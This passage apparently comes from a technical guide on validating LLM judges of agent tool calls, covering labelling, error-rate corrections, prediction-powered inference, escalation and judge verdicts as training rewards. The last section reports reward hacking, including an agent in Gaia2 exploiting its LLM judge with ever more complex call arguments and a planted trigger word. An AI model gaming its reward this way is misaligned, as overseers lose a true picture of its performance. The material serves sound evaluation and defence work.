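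In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 pairs of calls have a clear answer and 20 could go either way. When annotators have to choose, they reject 18 of the 20 unclear pairs.

| Judge | Clear pairs right (of 80) | Verdict on the 20 unclear pairs | Agreement with forced labels | Reasonable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | accepts all | 80% | 98% |
| B | 70 | rejects all | 88% | 90% |

Judge B scores higher against forced labels because it resolves doubt the same way the annotators do, even though it makes five times as many real errors. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen with forced labels performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller labels. The worked example in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold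 Labels* (2025), concerns toxic comments, which people disagree about more than they usually do about a check-in date. The drop in performance is probably smaller for tool calls, but nobody seems to have measured it.

A simple remedy is to add a third label, "either verdict is reasonable". In simulations for the earlier version, one rating per item with this label led to judges as good as three ratings without it. Annotators of tool calls also need a fourth label, "not enough information", for cases such as "NYC" that running the tool can settle.

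The evaluator can then count a verdict as an error only if no annotator would accept it, as in the last column of the table. Every verdict on an unclear pair then counts as correct, so the share of unclear pairs should be reported with the score. If that share is large, the labelling rule probably needs more work.

### Criteria that change during labelling

Annotators also change their minds as they work. Someone may reject the first three calls that add `nights: 1`, notice by the tenth that the extra argument never matters, and accept the rest. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this criteria drift. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that proposes automatic checks, asks users to grade some outputs, and keeps the checks that best match their grades. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, some of which depended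 on the outputs they had seen.

Nobody can therefore write a complete rule in advance. But if the rule keeps changing during labelling, early and late labels mean different things, and the inconsistency looks like judge error. The usual compromise is a pilot round in which annotators label perhaps 50 pairs, discuss them, and amend the rule. The evaluator then adds those pairs to the data used for revising the prompt and finalizes the rule before anyone labels the test set. If a test case still forces a change to the rule, the annotators have to relabel every earlier case that the change affects.

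More recent studies suggest that drift and real disagreement need different treatment. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the annotators met and closed a gap in their rule by agreeing to forgive missteps that the agent had corrected. Guerdan and colleagues' work is a reason not to settle every disagreement this way, because a meeting can also produce a single label for a case that deserves two.

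### The validation report and when to repeat it

A reader should be able to recalculate every figure in a validation report, which means that it has to include counts as well as percentages. It should contain:

- the labelling rule, the full judge prompt, and the exact model version and settings;
- the tools and agents that the pairs came from, and how the evaluator sampled and weighted them;
- how many people labelled each pair, what they could see, and how often they agreed before any discussion;
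- the four counts of accepted and rejected calls on the test set, with intervals for sensitivity and specificity;
- the judge's errors on unanimous cases, and separately for each kind of difference, such as dates, defaults and place names;
- how many times anyone ran a judge on the test set before the final measurement.

By this standard, the report on MM-ToolSandBox's agent judge is better than most. Its main omissions are a separate test set and a breakdown by agent. The 100 episodes came from five set-ups, 20 each, but the benchmark ranks 12 models, some far weaker than any in the sample.

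A judge needs to be validated again whenever its model or prompt changes, even if the change seems small. When Ma, Feng and colleagues replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Qwen as the agent judge and kept the same prompt, the success rates of the ten agents they rescored rose by 3 to 12 points. The smallest Qwen agent's rate almost doubled, from 11.6% to 21.3%. Qwen scored agents from its own family 6.8 points higher than Gemini did, and other agents 1.3 points higher. The agents' ranking hardly changed, and Huang and colleagues also found nearly the same ranking under three different judges, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the error rates have stayed the same.

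The old labelled pairs are enough for these changes, but each reuse makes it easier to overfit a prompt to them, so the evaluator should occasionally replace some of the pairs.

A new tool set or a new agent requires new labels, because the old pairs don't contain the new mistakes. Labels from hotel searches can't show whether a judge will detect a payment in the wrong currency. An updated agent may also stop making the crude errors that the judge caught easily, so that only subtle ones remain. The judge's specificity can then fall even though its model and prompt haven't changed.

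## Correcting scores for judge errors and dividing the work

An evaluator who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled calls can use them to correct the judge's pass rates. This corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. To get fewer wrong verdicts, the evaluator has to divide the work so that programs check the clear cases, the judge handles the rest, and people decide the doubtful ones.

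### From an observed pass rate to a true one

Suppose a share θ of an agent's calls is correct. The judge accepts most of these and some of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 70% of an agent's hotel searches, the true rate of correct searches is 0.55/0.80, or 68.75%. As a check, 10,000 searches at that rate include 6,875 correct ones, of which the judge accepts 6,531. It also accepts 469 of the 3,125 wrong ones, for a total of 7,000.

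Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The correction is small here because false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel, but it would be larger for a much weaker or stronger agent:

| True pass rate | Pass rate from this judge |
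|---|---|
| 20% | 31% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 91% |

This judge's scores are too high for agents whose true score is below 75% and too low for agents above it, which shrinks the differences between agents by a fifth. The formula restores the differences by dividing by 0.80, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

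### The cost of estimating the error rates

The evaluator only has estimates of the judge's error rates, which makes the corrected rate less certain than the raw one. Its variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of calls that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled calls that people considered correct and wrong.

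Suppose people have labelled 200 randomly chosen calls and found 138 correct and 62 wrong. From those labels alone, the 95% interval for the share of correct calls is about ±6.4 points. If the judge has also graded 2,000 other calls, the interval for the corrected rate is about ±5.3 points. Even if the judge graded a million more, the interval would only narrow to ±4.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

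A poor judge can make the estimate less accurate than one from the labels alone. Under a condition that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for this correction to help, however many calls it grades. At 90%, the correction helps only with agents whose true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on a different benchmark.

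They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but it's a poor guide to how many labels an evaluator needs. The example's judge has a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of the items, which is what it would pass if every item were wrong. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge passed 50% of the items, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

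### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's pass rate without needing the two error rates. The evaluator subtracts the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate on the labelled calls, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled calls. If the judge accepts 140 of the 200 labelled calls and people accept 138, the judge's pass rate is one percentage point too high. Its 70% pass rate on the other 2,000 calls becomes 69%.

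A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate on labelled calls + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled calls − judge's rate on labelled calls)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and does little damage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these intervals for the hotel searches:

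| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.3 points |
| PPI | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.74) | ±4.1 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula if the labelled calls are a random subset. With PPI++, the 200 labels in this example give as precise an estimate as nearly 500 labels would without a judge.

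PPI can give a wrong estimate if the labelled calls aren't a random sample. Suppose the evaluator picked them so that half were wrong. The judge accepts 15% of the wrong calls and rejects 5% of the correct ones, so on that set it overestimates the share of correct calls by five points. PPI would turn 70% into 65%, when the true rate is 68.75%. The correction formula would still be right, because it uses the error rates on correct and wrong calls separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and prefer the formula for that reason.

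But their simulations changed only the proportion of wrong items. Adding near-misses to a sample also changes the kinds of wrong calls it contains, so the evaluator has to weight the labels before using either method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI also assume the evaluator didn't choose items based on earlier results. Labels from cases chosen because they looked suspicious therefore need separate treatment.

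PPI++ is usually the better choice for a new evaluation with a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent or condition. As in any validation, the evaluator shouldn't reuse items from tuning the judge's prompt.

### When two agents make different mistakes

Suppose agent A is truly right on 60% of calls and agent B on 65%. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 for both, the judge gives them 63% and 67%, and the formula recovers the true rates. Now suppose A's mistakes are subtler, such as a search for the right city on the wrong night, and the judge's specificity on A's calls is only 0.75. A's pass rate becomes

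0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 67%

which is the same as B's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the shared specificity of 0.85, both become 65% and the real difference disappears. With a specificity of 0.65 on A's calls, A would score 71% and the formula would report 70%. The worse agent would then lead by five points after the correction, compared with four before it.

If the judge's true specificity for an agent is lower than the assumed value by d, the agent's corrected rate is too high by (1 − θ) × d/J. For A, that is 0.40 × 0.10/0.80, or 5 percentage points. With a weak judge whose J is 0.2, the same mismatch would make the rate 20 points too high.

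*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
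| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so applying the same correction to both was badly wrong, and the division magnified the error. Estimating error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead roughly threefold.

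Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. A difference that looks small is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges, yet the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the two models were practically level. An evaluator needs about 250 labelled wrong calls from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that specificity is 0.75 for one and 0.85 for the other. Someone with that many labels should probably use them directly in PPI++.

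The problem remains even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false differences in about 37% of comparisons, instead of the 5% the test should have allowed. In another example, with constructed data, a judge that favoured long answers found no benefit from a plainer writing style, although the true gain was 1.5 points out of 25. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per condition gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points. Similar mismatches probably explain some of the reordered rankings in Wang and colleagues' study of mobile agents.

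### Settling calls before they reach the judge

The fewer verdicts the judge gives, the less its errors matter. If rules settle 80% of calls correctly and the judge is wrong on 6% of the remaining 20%, it adds wrong verdicts on 1.2% of all calls. For the hotel agent, the work could go through these stages:

1. A program rejects calls that name an unknown tool, lack a required argument or have a value of the wrong type.
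2. It fills in the defaults that the server is known to apply, then accepts any call that now matches the reference exactly.
3. If execution is safe, it runs both remaining calls. It accepts searches that return the same non-empty list, and bookings that leave two copies of a simulated database in the same relevant state.
4. The judge receives the pairs that still differ, with the user's request, the schema and the full results.
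5. A person decides the cases where the judge is unsure, and every case where a mistake would be expensive.

A program should pass a case to the judge when its rule can't settle it. For example, "NYC" fails an exact match with "New York", but the program shouldn't reject the pair on that basis. If the rules rejected every mismatch, the judge would never see the false rejections and couldn't correct them. If the rules were wrong on even 2% of the 80% of cases they settle, they would add 1.6 percentage points to the overall error rate, more than the judge adds.

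Evaluators also have to measure the judge's 6% error rate on the cases it will actually receive, which are harder than average because the rules have removed the exact matches. A judge that errs on 1% of the easy calls and 6% of the hard ones errs on only 2% of the full mix. An evaluator who relied on that 2% would expect only a third of the errors the judge makes on the hard calls.

Dividing the work also makes the overall score less sensitive to errors in the statistical correction. Suppose programs settle 8,000 of 10,000 calls, the judge settles 1,700 and people settle 300. Only the judge's 1,700 verdicts need correcting, using labels for a random sample of those calls. If their pass rate is uncertain by ±10 points, that adds only ±1.7 points of uncertainty to the overall score. The evaluator can use people's verdicts on the 300 doubtful calls as they are, but should not use them to estimate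 the judge's error rates on the other 1,700, because people were given those 300 calls for being unusual.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

An evaluator can use a judge's own confidence to decide which cases to pass to a second judge. Li, Miao and colleagues tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) with JEV, a commercial scoring model that also appeared in Ma, Wang and colleagues' study of missing reference values. If the probability JEV assigns to its verdict reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra, a slower and more expensive judge, decides the case without seeing JEV's answer. JEV costs about 1/277 as much per verdict as GPT-6 Astra.

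In most of the tests, JEV had to choose the better of two answers. It judged each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. For RewardBench and JudgeBench, the researchers fixed the threshold using other pairs before looking at these results. The last row comes from a live test on two harder sets of questions, each with its own threshold.

| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Both, with escalation | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
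|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| These two combined (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41% |
| New questions, live (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combined result is slightly better than GPT-6 alone because the two models make different mistakes on RewardBench. RewardBench supplies 83% of the pairs, so the result is weak evidence about harder material. In the live test, escalation matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost. An evaluator with difficult cases can therefore expect to escalate most of them.

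Dividing the work this way depends on how well the first judge's confidence tracks its errors. JEV was right on 97.8% of the items where it gave a probability of 1, and on 55.1% of those where it gave less than 0.6. Its confidence separated correct verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench. GPT-6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are worse candidates for the first stage because more of their errors come with high confidence. On JudgeBench, 25% of GPT-6's errors and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 12% of JEV's.

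The signal weakens when something misleads the judge. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.84 when the answers had the same style but 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. On free-form answers without a reference, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, even though JEV's average confidence was 0.91. Escalation also can't fix errors that both judges make, and GPT-6 made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench.

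None of these tests involved tool calls. The closest one compared 150 multiple-choice replies with a reference answer, and JEV agreed with the labels on 94.0% and GPT-6 on 96.7%. In Ma, Wang and colleagues' study, JEV often rejected correct IDs that lay beyond its input limit. A stronger judge can fix that only if it receives the full history, so an escalated case should include more evidence than the first judge received.

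The evaluator needs labelled cases to set the threshold. Li and colleagues compare the two-stage system with the stronger judge on about 100 of them and allow a loss of at most two points. In their tests, choosing the cheapest threshold whose measured loss met that limit broke it on new data 40% to 50% of the time. They therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the loss:

average difference − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

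Each case scores −1 if only the stronger judge is right, +1 if only the two-stage system is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of these scores is s. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 gave a loss of exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3, so the rule raised the threshold to 0.95. This cut the risk of exceeding the limit to about 5%.

For tool calls, the threshold should also depend on what a mistake would cost. If a human review costs $2 and a wrongly accepted booking costs $200, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. A hotel search could have a much looser threshold. Some confident verdicts will still be wrong, so people should also review a small random sample of the calls the judge accepted with high confidence.

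### Verdicts as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is a judge's verdict, the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats false acceptances as the more dangerous error for this reason. The model can learn to exploit a weakness from repeated rewards alone, without seeing the judge's prompt or code.

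The correction formula can't help when single verdicts are used as training rewards. It subtracts the same number from every reward and divides the result by another fixed number, so a wrong call that the judge accepted still gets the same reward as a correct one. Many training methods also cancel this rescaling, because they subtract the average reward of a group of attempts and divide by the standard deviation.

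Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a tool-using agent with four billion parameters partly on verdicts from Qwen3-235B. This judge has no reference answer. It reads the request, the tool results and the agent's reply, and gives separate verdicts on whether the reply completes the task, whether its claims match the tool results, and whether those results contain enough evidence. A fixed table turns the verdicts into a reward:

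| Verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete, faithful and enough evidence | 1.5 |
| Faithful, but either incomplete or short of evidence | 0.5 |
| Enough evidence, but unfaithful claims | 0 |
| Too little evidence, and either incomplete or unfaithful | −0.5 |

On 100 episodes, the judge agreed with human labels 89% of the time on completeness, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on evidence. Yue and colleagues call this reliable, but the reward depends on all three verdicts. If the errors were independent, all three verdicts would be right in about 60% of episodes. Depending on how the errors overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 81%. Some wrong combinations of verdicts still produce the right reward. The paper doesn't report how often a bad episode earns the full reward of 1.5, which matters more than how often all three verdicts are right.

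Several features limit the effect of judge errors. Where a program can score the answer, its score replaces the judge's. The agent also earns up to 0.5 for finding and successfully calling the tools in a reference set, though this check ignores argument values. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success on ToolBench, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, from 31.9% to 49.7%. On API-Bank, which a program scores, success rose only from 20% to 24%, or two more tasks out of 50. But the agent did learn more than how to get high scores from a judge, since the accuracy of its API calls on API-Bank rose from 43.5% to 58.0%.

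In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using assistants, an agent learned to exploit the LLM judge that its reward checker used for flexible comparisons. On search tasks that needed only one write call, the agent filled the call's arguments with increasingly complex code, which the judge wrongly accepted. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on the style of the arguments.

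Studies differ on how much harm wrong rewards do, largely because they cover different kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random errors in up to 15% of groups of attempts lowered performance only gradually. But when the model could trigger a planted error with the word "python", its first-attempt success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When an LLM judge was the checker, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

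*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) attributes this to training a single model on all the tasks. A trick that works on many tasks gets reinforced repeatedly, while a lucky acceptance on one task doesn't. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each prompt, the effect disappeared. A judge that occasionally misreads a date may therefore do little harm when used as a reward. One that never checks omitted arguments, like a judge that follows Jain and colleagues' prompt literally, could teach an agent to leave out the number of adults in every hotel search.

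An evaluator can look for such patterns before training. *Gaia2* tested its checker on reference calls that had been changed in ways known to leave them correct or make them wrong. For the hotel search, the changes should include dropped arguments, empty values, very long text and instructions addressed to the judge.

The evaluator also has to have people label a fresh random sample at regular intervals during training, because the agent's mistakes change. Suppose the judge starts with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, and its pass rate rises from 55% to 75%. If those error rates still hold, the agent's true pass rate has risen from 50% to 75%. But if the agent has learned to make mistakes that the judge misses, and specificity has fallen to 0.50, the true rate is only 56%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which a language model's reward rose while its correctness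 fell. The developer should pause training if the judge's pass rate keeps rising while the pass rate from human labels doesn't.
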